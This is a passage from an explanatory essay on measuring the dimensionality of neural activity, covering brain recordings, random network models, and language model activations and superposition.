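| Gratings | 13.9 | 5.5 |
| Spontaneous activity | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Photographs | 48.0 | 93.9 |

Photographs needed more than three times as many linear dimensions as gratings, and about 17 times as many nonlinear latents. The linear model gives a lower number for photographs only because it explains less variance overall. The difference between the linear and nonlinear counts for gratings shows that some of a recording's dimensions can come from how neurons transform a simple input.

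The count for photographs is less certain than the others. The network was trained on only a few thousand examples, and Schmutz and colleagues acknowledge that a larger dataset or a different model might reveal a simpler description. The spontaneous recordings were much shorter than the sessions in which Stringer and colleagues found at least 100 reliable dimensions, and the analysis covered far fewer neurons. It also stopped at 95% of the predictable variance, so it could miss many weak dimensions. Given these differences, we can't safely conclude that spontaneous activity is simpler than responses to gratings.

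### When a stimulus lowers the count

In the taste cortex of rats, dimensionality fell when a stimulus arrived. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* compares the five seconds before a sweet, salty, sour or bitter taste with the five seconds after it, using groups of three to nine neurons recorded together. The participation ratio averaged 2.6 before a taste and 2.0 afterwards, and the difference remained when the researchers matched the number and length of the trials.

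Between trials, each additional neuron raised the participation ratio by about 0.57. In the first second after a taste, each additional neuron raised it by only 0.07, and the increase per neuron then recovered to about 0.38. Taste delivery seems to briefly put the neurons into a more predictable sequence of states.

This doesn't contradict the results from visual cortex, because the researchers calculated the participation ratio separately for each taste. They compared one stimulus with none, whereas Harris's group compared large sets of stimuli. If each of two tastes confined activity to its own line in state space, the dimensionality would be one for either taste but could be close to two for both together. Using more varied tastes could therefore raise the dimensionality across all of them, even though each taste lowers it on its own.

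The two conditions also differ in more than the stimulus. A rat that has just received a bitter liquid is likely to move its mouth and become more alert, while a rat between trials can behave freely. The NTC does not apply to the time between trials, so it makes no prediction for this comparison.

Connections between neurons could produce the same effect. The researchers simulated a network in which excitatory neurons form clusters with strong internal connections. Without a stimulus, different clusters switch on and off at irregular times. A stimulus drives some clusters more than others, which makes the sequence less varied. The participation ratio in the simulations averaged 2.9 without a stimulus and 2.4 with one. The researchers had not tuned the model to match the rat data. The connections stayed the same throughout, so a circuit can influence dimensionality without fixing it at one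 value.

### Combinations of features in prefrontal cortex

More complex tasks often require an animal to combine several pieces of information. In one experiment, two monkeys had to remember two objects and the order in which they appeared. The first object was one of four, and the second was one of the remaining three. In some blocks of trials the monkeys then had to recognise the sequence, and in others they had to recall it by looking at the objects in the right order. The 12 possible sequences and two tasks made 24 conditions. The researchers recorded 237 neurons in lateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in working memory.

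Many of these neurons had mixed selectivity, meaning they responded to combinations of features. For example, one neuron responded to a particular first object, but more strongly when the task was recognition. Such a response is nonlinear if it isn't the sum of one effect for the object and another for the task. If every neuron only added separate effects, the average responses could vary along only seven directions: three for the first object, three for the second and one for the task. Nonlinear combinations can add directions beyond these seven.

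The researchers measured dimensionality by testing which groups of conditions a simple downstream neuron could separate using the population's activity. This neuron, called a linear readout, weights and sums its inputs and responds if the total passes a threshold. Suppose three conditions produce activity at three points along a line. There are eight ways to divide them into those that should trigger a response and those that shouldn't, but a linear readout can achieve only six. It can't respond to the middle point alone, or to the two outer points alone. If the middle point moves off the line, all eight become possible.

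For a larger number of conditions, the researchers estimated dimensionality as

d = log₂(number of achievable divisions)

With 24 conditions, there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible divisions. If readouts can make all of them, d is 24. The researchers tested the readouts on trials not used for training, so that chance patterns in the noise would not inflate the estimate.

After the first object, there were eight conditions, and the estimated dimensionality rose to eight as the researchers included more neurons. After the second object, the number of conditions tripled to 24, and the estimate also rose to 24, in the same neurons and during the same trials. A simulated population in which each neuron responded to a single feature reached fewer than eight dimensions at this stage. The later period also placed a greater load on memory, but that is part of what made the task more complex.

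A count of 24 is less remarkable than a participation ratio of 24 would be, because the method fully counts a weak direction as long as the readout can use it, whereas the participation ratio would almost ignore it. For populations larger than 237 neurons, the researchers also had to create artificial neurons by swapping the object labels in real responses. The task allowed no more than 24 dimensions, so the result can't show whether the circuit has a limit somewhat higher than that.

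The monkeys' errors are evidence that the task alone does not determine dimensionality. The researchers used 121 neurons to compare correct and incorrect trials in the recall blocks, which had 12 conditions. Estimated dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials but significantly lower on error trials. The drop came from the nonlinear part of the responses. The neurons still carried accurate information about which objects the monkey had seen, so forgetting alone does not explain the drop.

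The stimuli and instructions were the same on correct and incorrect trials, so a simpler task can't explain the lower dimensionality on incorrect trials. The researchers suggest that influences unrelated to the task disrupted the way the neurons combined information. The result is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the lower dimensionality caused the mistakes.

Dimensionality can also fall with practice. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports recordings from 376 prefrontal neurons in two macaques, starting with the monkeys' first session on a new task. The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape, and only the combination of the two predicted whether they would get a reward. Dimensionality fell as they learned, although the task stayed the same. The researchers moved the electrodes between sessions and so sampled different neurons at each stage of learning,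 but they grouped several sessions into each stage. If the effect is general, recordings from highly trained animals will show lower dimensionality than the task's complexity suggests.

### Varied forces and natural movements

In studies of motor cortex, richer behaviour often means a wider range of movements. *Flexible neural control of motor units* (Marshall et al., 2022) showed that a narrow range can hide some of the dimensions of motor unit activity. A motor unit is a motoneuron in the spinal cord together with the muscle fibres it controls. In the traditional account, all the motor units in a muscle receive one common command and become active in a fixed order as force increases, which would make their activity one-dimensional. Marshall and colleagues had a monkey produce many patterns of force, including rapid changes, and found that describing the motor units' activity accurately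 required several commands rather than one.

*Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* extends this approach to the cortex. Two macaques pushed on a fixed handle to control the height of a Pac-Man figure on a screen so that it met a moving line of dots. The line traced 12 patterns of force for one monkey and 11 for the other. The researchers recorded populations of about 1,000 neurons in primary motor cortex, along with individual motor units. Activity was high-dimensional in motor cortex but low-dimensional in the motoneurons.

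The monkeys only had to push forward with varying force, so the movement had one degree of freedom. The task was demanding because the force had to change over time in many different ways. The task was the same for cortex and motoneurons, so it can't explain the contrast between them. Comparing the result with older studies of reaching is harder, because the newer recordings covered both more varied behaviour and about ten times as many neurons.

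*Motor Cortical Computations Underlying Natural Dexterous Movement in Freely Flying Bats* reports that activity in the bats' motor cortex during flight had several times as many dimensions as earlier studies had found in constrained tasks. Different groups of neurons became active on successive wingbeats, and some neurons followed the phase of the wingbeat with up to millisecond precision.

The researchers link this to the complexity of flight, but the bats repeated their flight paths very precisely, so the range of movements may not have been wide. Rapid changes in activity would shorten the correlation length and raise the NTC even for a single, repeated flight. The comparison is also between bats in one study and mostly different animals in others, so differences in species, recording method and data analysis could all contribute to the gap.

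A commentary in The Transmitter notes that motor cortex appears to have more dimensions across a broad set of behaviours than during simple reaching. Researchers can test this in the same animal by recording the same neurons during several behaviours. *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* compares the dimensionality of each task with that of all the tasks combined. The closer the combined dimensionality is to that of a single task, the more the tasks' manifolds overlap.

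Neural manifolds in dorsal premotor cortex changed substantially from task to task, but those in primary motor and somatosensory cortex did not. The result for primary motor cortex agrees with Gallego and colleagues' finding that manifolds stay similar across related wrist and hand tasks. More varied behaviour should therefore add more dimensions in premotor cortex than in primary motor cortex. Comparisons that combine tasks need care, however, because the longer recording can by itself raise the number of dimensions measured.

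## Can a dimension count separate a task limit from a circuit limit?

A recording may have few dimensions because the task is simple, because the circuit favours a few patterns of activity, or because the recording is short. In *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, Zehui Zhao, Michael Pasek and Ilya Nemenman studied the effect of short recordings. They asked whether a model network with no special organisation would have as few dimensions as the monkey reaching data.

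### A network with random wiring

The network has 800 model neurons, each receiving a weighted sum of the firing rates in the network. The weights are drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, so a connection is as likely to inhibit as to excite. A neuron's firing rate depends on its total input but levels off when that input is very strongly positive or negative. Each neuron also receives a random, constant external input. One set of these external inputs represents one behavioural context, meaning any period in which the input to the circuit stays roughly the same.

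If the weights are weak and there is no external input, activity dies away. Above a critical weight strength, activity keeps fluctuating chaotically around an average pattern. Zhao and colleagues mostly used weights three times the critical strength. The wiring doesn't push activity towards a few particular patterns, and given enough time the fluctuations occupy a number of dimensions proportional to the number of neurons.

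### How recording length caps the count

A short recording captures only a small part of this wandering. The network produces roughly one new, unrelated pattern per correlation time τ, so a recording of length T contains about T/τ of them. When T is much longer than τ, the result can be written as

1/D = 1/D∞ + τ/T

where D is the measured participation ratio and D∞ is the value that an unlimited recording would give. The table shows D for three hypothetical circuits. The first column of results is approximate, because four correlation times is not much longer than one.

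| D∞ | D when T = 4τ | D when T = 10τ | D when T = 1,000τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 19.6 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 9.1 | 90.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 9.9 | 500 |

After ten correlation times, a circuit with 1,000 dimensions looks almost the same as one with 100. Ten is realistic, because Zhao and colleagues put the correlation time in cortex at around 100 milliseconds and the duration of a typical behaviour at around a second. To reach a thousand correlation times, an animal would have to keep its behaviour steady for 100 seconds.

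This cap is closely related to neural task complexity (NTC). Zhao and colleagues define τ differently from Gao and colleagues, and for a bell-shaped similarity curve, Zhao's τ is about 1.25 times as large. With Zhao's definition, T/τ is exactly the NTC of a task that varies only in time.

### The comparison with reaching monkeys

For their comparison, Zhao and colleagues read values off a plot by Gao and colleagues, which shows the dimensionality of neural activity during stretches of a reach in a single direction. For stretches shorter than about one correlation time, the network's dimensionality did not match the monkeys'. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to details they had not tried to model, such as how a single neuron's firing rate rises and falls. For longer stretches, the network's dimensionality was as low as that of the recordings.

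However, the possible counts at these durations vary by only about three dimensions, and they differ only slightly from the count predicted for neurons that don't interact. A full 600-millisecond reach lasts less than four of monkey H's correlation times, as Zhao and colleagues define them. The first column of the table shows that very different circuits would give nearly the same count. The match therefore shows that low dimensionality doesn't require specially organised wiring, but it can't show that motor cortex is wired at random.

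The comparison is also weak because the theory is least reliable where the counts are lowest, in networks with strong external input that are close to the point where chaotic fluctuations stop. In addition, the model describes fluctuations within one continuous recording, whereas the monkey data are averages over about 150 or more trials per direction. If each simulated trial began in a slightly different state, chaos would make the trials diverge, and averaging would remove most of the activity that the model is supposed to explain.

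### Four more informative measurements

Zhao and colleagues propose four other measurements and calculate the value of each for a random network. A clear departure from these values would suggest that the circuit has additional structure.

Experimenters could vary the strength of the input and track the dimensionality of the fluctuations. In the random network, as the input gets stronger, this dimensionality first rises to about 50% above its value without input, then falls. Weak input mostly affects the directions in which activity already varies most. Neurons can't fire beyond their limits, so the variance in these directions stops growing first and the variance becomes more even across directions. Strong input pushes many neurons to their limits, which weakens their influence on one another and reduces the dimensionality. This rise and fall should be easier to detect than a particular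 number of dimensions, and the theory predicts it for a wide range of connection strengths. A circuit that didn't show the rise and fall would differ from the random network in some important way. The prediction is clearest for long recordings, though, and few natural behaviours stay constant for long enough.

Comparing average activity in two contexts would mainly test assumptions about single neurons. In the random network, the two average patterns are nearly as similar as the inputs that produce them, and this similarity depends mainly on how individual neurons respond to input. A mismatch with recorded activity would therefore reveal little about wiring. The comparison does have the advantage that a short recording is enough to estimate an average pattern.

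The orientation of the fluctuations is more sensitive to wiring. If Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices for the two contexts, their orientation similarity is

OS = Tr(Σ₁Σ₂) / √(Tr(Σ₁²) × Tr(Σ₂²))

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose activity has variances of 3 and 1 along two directions in one context, and 1 and 3 in the other. The participation ratio is 1.6 in both contexts, but the orientation similarity is only 6/10, or 0.6. In the random network, strong inputs with a correlation of about 0.95 can produce similar average patterns but fluctuations with quite different orientations. If the orientation in a real circuit stayed the same while the dimensionality fell, some structure would have to be protecting the correlations between neurons.

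Short recordings distort this measure too. With a D∞ of 100 and a recording of ten correlation times, two separate recordings of the same context would have a similarity of about 0.09 instead of 1. The similarity expected by chance with 800 neurons is about 0.01, so experimenters would need to compare their results with chance rather than with 1.

The last proposal is to count the dimensions of the average patterns across many contexts. The formula has the same form as before, with the number of contexts in place of T/τ. If the limit is 100 dimensions, eight contexts give 7.4 dimensions and 100 contexts give 50. If the limit is 20, they give 5.7 and 16.7. Slower growth than predicted for a random network would suggest that the circuit restricts activity more than random wiring does. Zhao and colleagues made this comparison with prefrontal recordings by Bartolo and colleagues and found values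 close to the prediction. But Zhao and colleagues had to assume that each two-image block of trials counted as two contexts. Also, the dimensionality reported for the recordings was the number of components that explain 80% of the variance, while the prediction is for the participation ratio.

### Does the NTC assume what it should explain?

The NTC divides the range of a task by correlation lengths measured in the brain. These lengths reflect how smoothly neural activity varies, and that smoothness may itself come from the circuit. If so, the NTC partly reflects the circuit, even though it looks like a limit set by the task.

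Monkey H had an NTC of 10.5, with a τ of 126 milliseconds. Suppose another monkey makes exactly the same reaches, but its neural activity changes twice as fast. Its τ would be 63 milliseconds and its NTC 20.9, so the bound would double although the task is the same. If both monkeys' activity had 7.1 dimensions, the first would be at 68% of its bound and the second at 34%. A researcher might conclude that the task limits dimensionality in the first monkey and the circuit limits it in the second.

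The opposite mistake is also possible. If τ were 252 milliseconds, the slower activity would halve the NTC to 5.2. Activity with 4.5 dimensions would then be at 86% of this limit, and the task would seem to explain the low count.

Interactions between neurons in a circuit can produce smoothness. In the random network, they make the correlation time typically around five times the time constant of a single model neuron. In a real animal, smoothness could also come from slowly changing sensory input or from the mechanics of the arm, which can't change direction instantly. Data analysis adds a little more smoothness. Gao and colleagues smoothed the spikes with a 20-millisecond bell curve. This accounts for only about 6 of monkey H's 126 milliseconds, if the 20 milliseconds is the curve's standard deviation and the underlying similarity curve is bell-shaped. Small differences in timing between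 trials would blur the average further, by an unknown amount.

The objection doesn't affect the theorem. Gao and colleagues list smoothness alongside task simplicity, and they use "circuit constraint" only for limits beyond those two. Their prediction about richer tasks also holds if the circuit sets the correlation lengths, as long as those lengths don't change with the task. But a dimension count close to the NTC doesn't show that the task alone keeps the count low, so "task limit" is a misleading name for the NTC.

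### What intrinsic and embedding dimensionality reveal

The NTC limits only embedding dimensionality, the number of linear directions that activity occupies. Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that this number reflects how a circuit processes information, while intrinsic dimensionality reflects what information the activity contains.

For example, the activity of head-direction cells forms a twisted ring. A researcher who used only PCA would find several dimensions and could miss that one variable, the direction of the mouse's head, accounts for them.

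Chaudhuri and colleagues studied these cells in mice during foraging and rapid eye movement sleep. The ring persisted in sleep, when a mouse has no task and isn't looking around, so task demands can't explain it. The circuit is a much more plausible source. Here, the shape of the activity and its presence during sleep are better evidence than either dimension count.

Embedding dimensionality can be higher than a task strictly requires. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe an experiment in which a monkey had to reproduce a time interval in one context and produce one 50% longer in the other. The intervals it produced in the two contexts formed a single continuous range, so one variable could have specified when to respond. Yet activity in the dorsomedial frontal cortex separated the two contexts along an additional direction.

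One possible reason is that separate directions let other neurons read the context and the interval without confusing them. Jazayeri and Ostojic note that more dimensions can make different variables easier to extract, but too many can make it harder to generalise to new situations. The best number of dimensions would then depend on both how many variables the task contains and what the circuit does with the information.

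Measuring both intrinsic and embedding dimensionality could therefore help to interpret recordings from a richer task. If the intrinsic dimensionality rises when a variable is added to the task, the activity contains new information. If it rises but the embedding dimensionality stays the same, that information lies within directions the activity already used.

### Weak directions can still matter

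The participation ratio gives little weight to directions with low variance, but other neurons may still respond to activity along them. If activity has a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, the participation ratio is 1.02, so the activity looks one-dimensional. But a linear readout can respond to the weak direction alone if its weights cancel out activity along the strong one. How well this works depends on the signal-to-noise ratio along the weak direction, not on that direction's share of the total variance.

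Motor cortex may use a similar arrangement. Jazayeri and Ostojic report that neural activity during movement preparation and activity during the movement itself lie in perpendicular sets of directions. If muscles respond only to activity along the movement directions, the monkey can prepare without moving. An analyst who kept only the strongest components during the movement could discard the preparatory activity, even though the movement depends on it. They caution that there is little direct evidence that the brain uses perpendicular readouts.

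Weak activity can also affect what the network does later. In the chain network that Gao and colleagues simulated, removing the low-variance patterns near the start of the chain would barely change the dimension count at that moment, but it would weaken the activity that followed.

A circuit can therefore use more signals than the limit on its participation ratio. Monkey H's dimension count of 7.1, for example, does not mean that seven signals are enough to control its arm.

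### Is dimensionality a red herring?

In *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, an essay in The Transmitter, Perich (2026) argues that researchers who call neural activity low-dimensional and those who call it high-dimensional probably don't disagree, because they use the same word for different things. For example, a printed sheet of paper is still a two-dimensional surface when it is folded into a three-dimensional origami crane. You need the three-dimensional shape to describe the crane's wings, but you have to unfold the paper to read the text.

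Perich's main neural example is a recording of grid cells, which help rats keep track of where they are. In a PCA, the activity of hundreds of these cells mostly occupied about six dimensions. A nonlinear analysis then showed that it lay on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The activity can validly be described as two-, three- or six-dimensional, because the surface is two-dimensional, a doughnut is a three-dimensional shape, and the recorded activity spreads along about six linear directions. Similarly, if an analyst needs 900 of 1,000 components to reconstruct the activity relevant to a behaviour, that activity might still lie on a simpler surface within those 900 dimensions. Perich worries that arguments over whether activity is "high" or "low" dimensional distract from the processes that neuroscientists want to understand.

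Agreeing on a definition of dimensionality resolves some disputes, such as the apparent conflict between a participation ratio that levels off and a growing count of reliable dimensions. But it doesn't settle whether the task or the circuit limits dimensionality. Researchers who all use the participation ratio of trial-averaged activity can still disagree about whether it would rise if an animal did a more complex task, and an experiment could show who is right. Perich himself says that low dimensionality is probably to be expected in simple laboratory tasks, which is a claim about its cause.

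The grid cells support a narrower version of his argument. The rats explored a two-dimensional environment, so a two-dimensional surface could come from either the task or the circuit. The surface's doughnut shape, or torus, is better evidence for a circuit limit, because an ordinary floor doesn't require activity to loop back on itself in two directions, and theorists had predicted the torus before anyone found it. A single dimension count is often a poor guide to the cause of low dimensionality. How the count changes when experimenters vary the task or the length of the recording can reveal much more.

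### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would be to record the same neurons while an animal performs several tasks of increasing complexity. A monkey could begin with straight reaches to eight targets. It could then reach different distances in the same time, move around obstacles, and finally do all of this with different loads on its arm. The researchers would have to calculate the NTC from the recordings at each stage, because a new task parameter adds little to the NTC if neural activity hardly changes along it.

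Suppose the four stages have NTCs of 10, 20, 40 and 80. The table compares two possible outcomes. In the first, dimensionality stays at 60% of the NTC, which is about the average for monkeys H and G. In the second, the circuit has a ceiling of 15 dimensions, and dimensionality follows Zhao and colleagues' formula with the NTC in place of T/τ. That substitution is only for illustration.

| NTC | Dimensionality with no circuit ceiling | Dimensionality with a ceiling of 15 |
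|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 12 | 8.6 |
| 40 | 24 | 10.9 |
| 80 | 48 | 12.6 |

The simplest task can't separate the two explanations, but their predicted dimension counts differ fourfold for the most complex one. Detecting 48 dimensions would probably take about 500 neurons, because Gao and colleagues found that the measured value levels off at around ten neurons per dimension.

Every task should use the same time window and the same number of trials per condition, since longer windows and leftover noise can raise the dimension count. More complex tasks also have more conditions, so the researchers should repeat the analysis with equal numbers of conditions from each task. The monkey needs similar practice at every stage, because dimensionality can fall during learning.

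Zhao and colleagues also recommend reporting dimensionality for several window lengths, along with the correlation time and how it was defined. Two laboratories using different definitions could report correlation times of 126 and 158 milliseconds for the same data.

A further comparison would address the smoothness objection. The monkey could make the same reach at normal speed and at half speed, taking 600 and 1,200 milliseconds. If neural activity stretches with the movement, τ will double and T/τ will stay at about 4.8. If the circuit determines the timescale of the activity regardless of movement speed, τ will remain at 126 milliseconds and T/τ will rise to about 9.5.

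Even a clear ceiling could come from either the connections within the recorded area or a limited set of inputs to it. Researchers could investigate this by using optogenetics, which controls genetically modified neurons with light, to drive the circuit with many unrelated patterns. If the activity then occupied far more dimensions than in any of the tasks, the limited inputs would probably be the cause. If it stayed near 15 dimensions under all the patterns, the local connections would be the more likely cause.

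## How the argument applies to artificial neural networks

Gao and Ganguli ended their discussion of task complexity by imagining that neuroscientists could record every neuron in a circuit while an animal behaved, map all the connections and follow how they change with learning. Even then, it wouldn't be obvious how to turn those data into an understanding of the circuit. Researchers who study artificial neural networks are already in this position. They know the strength of every connection, the activity of every unit, the learning rule and the training data, and they can run almost any experiment. Yet Gao and Ganguli wrote in 2015 that a meaningful understanding of these networks was still missing.

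Gao and Ganguli took their standard of understanding from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that we understand a theory if we can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. For a network, this would mean predicting some of its behaviour without simulating it in detail. They also asked how few measurements would be enough for such a prediction. They didn't expect the answers to apply directly to brains, but they thought that looking for them could change which experiments neuroscientists choose.

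Gao and Ganguli did not extend their theory to artificial networks, but doing so requires little further argument. Recording every unit removes the worry that unrecorded units behave differently, but a researcher who runs the network on only a handful of similar inputs will still see only the activity that those inputs produce.

### Counting prompts instead of conditions

A language model predicts how a text continues. It divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has 768 activations per token. The state space for one layer and one token position therefore has 768 axes, and each prompt gives one point in it.

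PCA measures how points spread around their mean, and P points can spread in at most P − 1 directions. If a researcher gives GPT-2 seven prompts that differ only in the day of the week, the activations at any one layer and position span at most six dimensions out of a possible 768. This limit comes from the number of prompts, not from compression by the model, and it would be the same for a model with a million activations per token or one with random connections. Repeating the prompts would not raise the limit, because the same text always produces the same activations.

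The limit can also vary within a prompt. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used 49 prompts, one for each combination of seven numbers and seven days. The prompts open with the same sentence and end with a phrase such as "Two days from Monday is". In models of this kind, the activations at a token depend only on the text up to that point. During the shared opening sentence, all 49 prompts therefore give identical activations, which span zero dimensions. At the number, there are seven different texts, so the activations span at most six dimensions. At the day, there are 49 texts and at most 48 dimensions. If the number and the day each added a separate effect to the activations, the limit at the day would be 12.

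With thousands of prompts, the number of activations becomes the tighter limit, but a shortage of prompts can still lower the count. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* derives an approximate rule for this. When researchers record every unit, it reduces to

1/D = 1/P + 1/D∞

where D is the measured participation ratio and D∞ is the value for an unlimited supply of prompts of the same kind. The form is the same as in Zhao and colleagues' rule for short recordings. If D∞ is 100, then 50 prompts would give about 33 and 500 prompts about 83.

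*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* also tests a correction for this bias on Llama 3, a language model from Meta with 4,096 activations per token. The test used activations at the last token of each of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected participation ratio was much too low. Correcting for the number of sentences removed most of the error, while correcting for the number of units made almost no difference, as expected when no units are missing. The correction treats the prompts as a random sample of the inputs of interest, so it can estimate the result for more sentences of the same kind but not for a different kind of text.

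### Nothing between Monday and Tuesday

The continuous version of neural task complexity (NTC) divides the range of each task parameter by a correlation length, so it requires parameters that can vary smoothly, such as the direction of a monkey's reach. The day named in a prompt can't vary this way, because there is no token between "Monday" and "Tuesday", so for text it makes more sense to count distinct prompts.

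A model could still place its tokens along a smooth curve and use the points in between. Engels and colleagues found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, adding "very early" moved a day's activations towards those of the previous day, and "very late" moved them towards those of the next. This suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

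Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this idea in three models in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026). They averaged the activations for each day of the week and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Starting at an early layer, they shifted the activations along the curve in equal steps. The model's predictions hardly changed near each day's average and changed quickly between days, as if the model were switching among seven states.

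Gupta and colleagues also checked what the gaps between neighbouring days might represent. In Llama 3.1 8B, these days were 44 to 60 degrees apart on the circle, but clock times moved the activations around it by at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved them about as little. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large shift in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

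Part of the step pattern came from the model's tendency to predict day names, since the pattern weakened but did not disappear when Gupta and colleagues excluded those words from the predictions. Days are also discrete, and the researchers did not test continuous quantities such as colour, which a smooth bound might suit better. For weekdays, though, a correlation length measured along the fitted curve would describe the curve more than the model.

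The same experiments show how a narrow template can hide a dimension. When Gupta and colleagues combined 22 clock times with the seven days, the first principal component mostly followed the time, and the circle of days lay in the second and third. The time direction was almost perpendicular to the plane of the circle. Seven prompts without a clock time would have shown the circle but not this larger source of variation.

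Activations varied even more in ordinary text. In about 33,000 short excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day had a typical spread across the plane of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Most of this spread came from the preceding words, which moved the activations for all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted that shared movement, the spread fell to 0.23.

### When a few activations dominate the count

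A low participation ratio can also have a cause unrelated to the variety of the prompts. In many language models, the first token of a text acquires enormous activations in the middle layers, whatever the text is about. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proved that these activations must make one direction dominate when an analyst pools all the tokens of a text without subtracting their mean.

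Let S be the squared length of the first token's activation vector, and R the sum of the squared lengths for all the other tokens. The leading direction accounts for at least S/(S + R) of the total squared length, so the participation ratio can't exceed (1 + R/S)². If the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of 100 others, S is 10,000 times the squared length of an ordinary token's vector, and R is 100 times that squared length. The leading direction then accounts for at least 99% of the total, and the participation ratio is at most about 1.02, however varied the other 100 tokens are.

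Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the explanation in Llama 3 8B by removing the contribution that makes the first token's activations so large. They measured concentration with an entropy score, which is close to zero when the activations lie almost entirely along a single direction. The score normally fell to 0.02, but after the intervention it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5. In Pythia 410M, a smaller model, the large activations appeared at the same layer for every input, which suggests that they come from the model rather than the prompts.

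Comparing one position across many prompts avoids much of this problem. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the first token's activations become nearly the same across inputs. Subtracting their mean would therefore remove most of them, and an analysis of only the last token would not include them.

An activation with a large average can dominate the total variance even if it varies by only a small fraction of that average. Suppose 767 activations vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 50. Its standard deviation is only 5% of its average, but its variance is 2,500, compared with 767 for the others combined. The participation ratio is about 1.7, but would be 767 without that one activation.

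Analysts can rescale the activations, as Gao and colleagues did with the monkeys' firing rates, or recompute the dimensionality without the largest activations. If the result changes from 1.7 to several hundred, the first number was a poor measure of how the model responds to its prompts.

### Networks trained on a toy task and networks tested on one

Researchers often train small networks to do one simple task and then study them. A standard example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock face, so that 9 + 5 is 2 when there are 12 numbers. Engels and colleagues review this work, including studies by Nanda and colleagues (2023) and Zhong and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023). Networks that learned the general rule placed the numbers around circles and used the circles to calculate the answer.

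The "clock" algorithm adds angles. If a and b lie at angles A and B, the network can find the position of their sum from products of coordinates:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

The "pizza" algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the line identifies the answer. The two algorithms can start from the same circle, which occupies two linear directions, so counting the dimensions of the number representations would not reveal which algorithm a network had learned.

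A network that only adds pairs drawn from 12 numbers has 144 possible ordered pairs as inputs, so a researcher can run it on all of them. If the activations have few dimensions across all 144, the task has no other prompts that could reveal more, and the network itself may be simple. That simplicity would still result from the task, because training never rewarded the network for representing anything else, but it would also be a property of the network's connections. It is therefore hard to distinguish a task limit from a circuit limit in a network that has only ever had one task.

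A large language model that answers the same 144 questions differs from a network whose entire vocabulary is 12 numbers. The language model was trained on a huge range of text, and the questions draw on a small part of what it learned, so a low dimension count shows only that these questions produce few patterns. Widening the inputs can distinguish the two cases, because the language model can take other inputs and the 12-number network has none.

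Engels and colleagues later examined how much of the toy result carries over to language models, using the 49 weekday problems and 144 similar problems about months. Llama 3 8B solved 29 of the first set and 143 of the second, while Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125. GPT-2 also arranges days and months in circles, but it solved 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would give, so representing a cycle is evidently not enough to calculate with it.

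To test whether the two larger models used their circles, the researchers moved a day's position on the circle to another day's and replaced the rest of that token's activations with their average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping all of the token's activations. The circle therefore carries the identity of the day to later parts of the model.

This doesn't show that the model adds by moving around the circle, as a toy network might. Gupta and colleagues cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), who report that Llama solves problems about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition. The two findings are compatible, because a model could read the day from a circle and then do the sum in some other way. They suggest that a toy network can be a good guide to a large model's representations but not to its calculations.

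### More features than dimensions

Even a correct dimension count can understate how much a network represents. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether the text is in French. In the simplest case, each feature has its own direction in state space, and activity along that direction shows how strongly the feature is present. If the directions had to be perpendicular, a model with 768 activations could have at most 768 features.

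According to the superposition hypothesis, which Engels and colleagues restate from work by Elhage and colleagues (2022), models get round this limit by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The activations at a token are then a sum

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

where each v is a feature's direction and each f is its strength. The sum can have many more terms than x has entries, as long as most of the strengths are zero for any given input.

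For example, a network could represent five features in a plane by assigning each a vector of length 1 that points to a different corner of a regular pentagon. To read a feature, the network measures how far the activity extends along that feature's vector. If only one feature is present, its reading is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81, so a threshold of 0.5 identifies the right one. Counting the activity's dimensions would correctly give two, but the network represents five features.

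The scheme fails when features occur together. If the first and third are both present, each reads only 0.19, while the second, which lies between them and is absent, reads 0.62. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. It also works better in spaces with more dimensions, which have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions.

A single feature can also need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues argue that the circle of weekdays is a two-dimensional feature because no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. They found it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large learned dictionary. They consider their evidence for multi-dimensional features preliminary, and they found few that they could interpret.

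A narrow prompt set makes it still harder to infer the number of features, because features that are absent from every prompt, or equally strong in all of them, add nothing to the variance. For example, a set of arithmetic questions would reveal almost nothing about how a model represents French.

### What broad text shows

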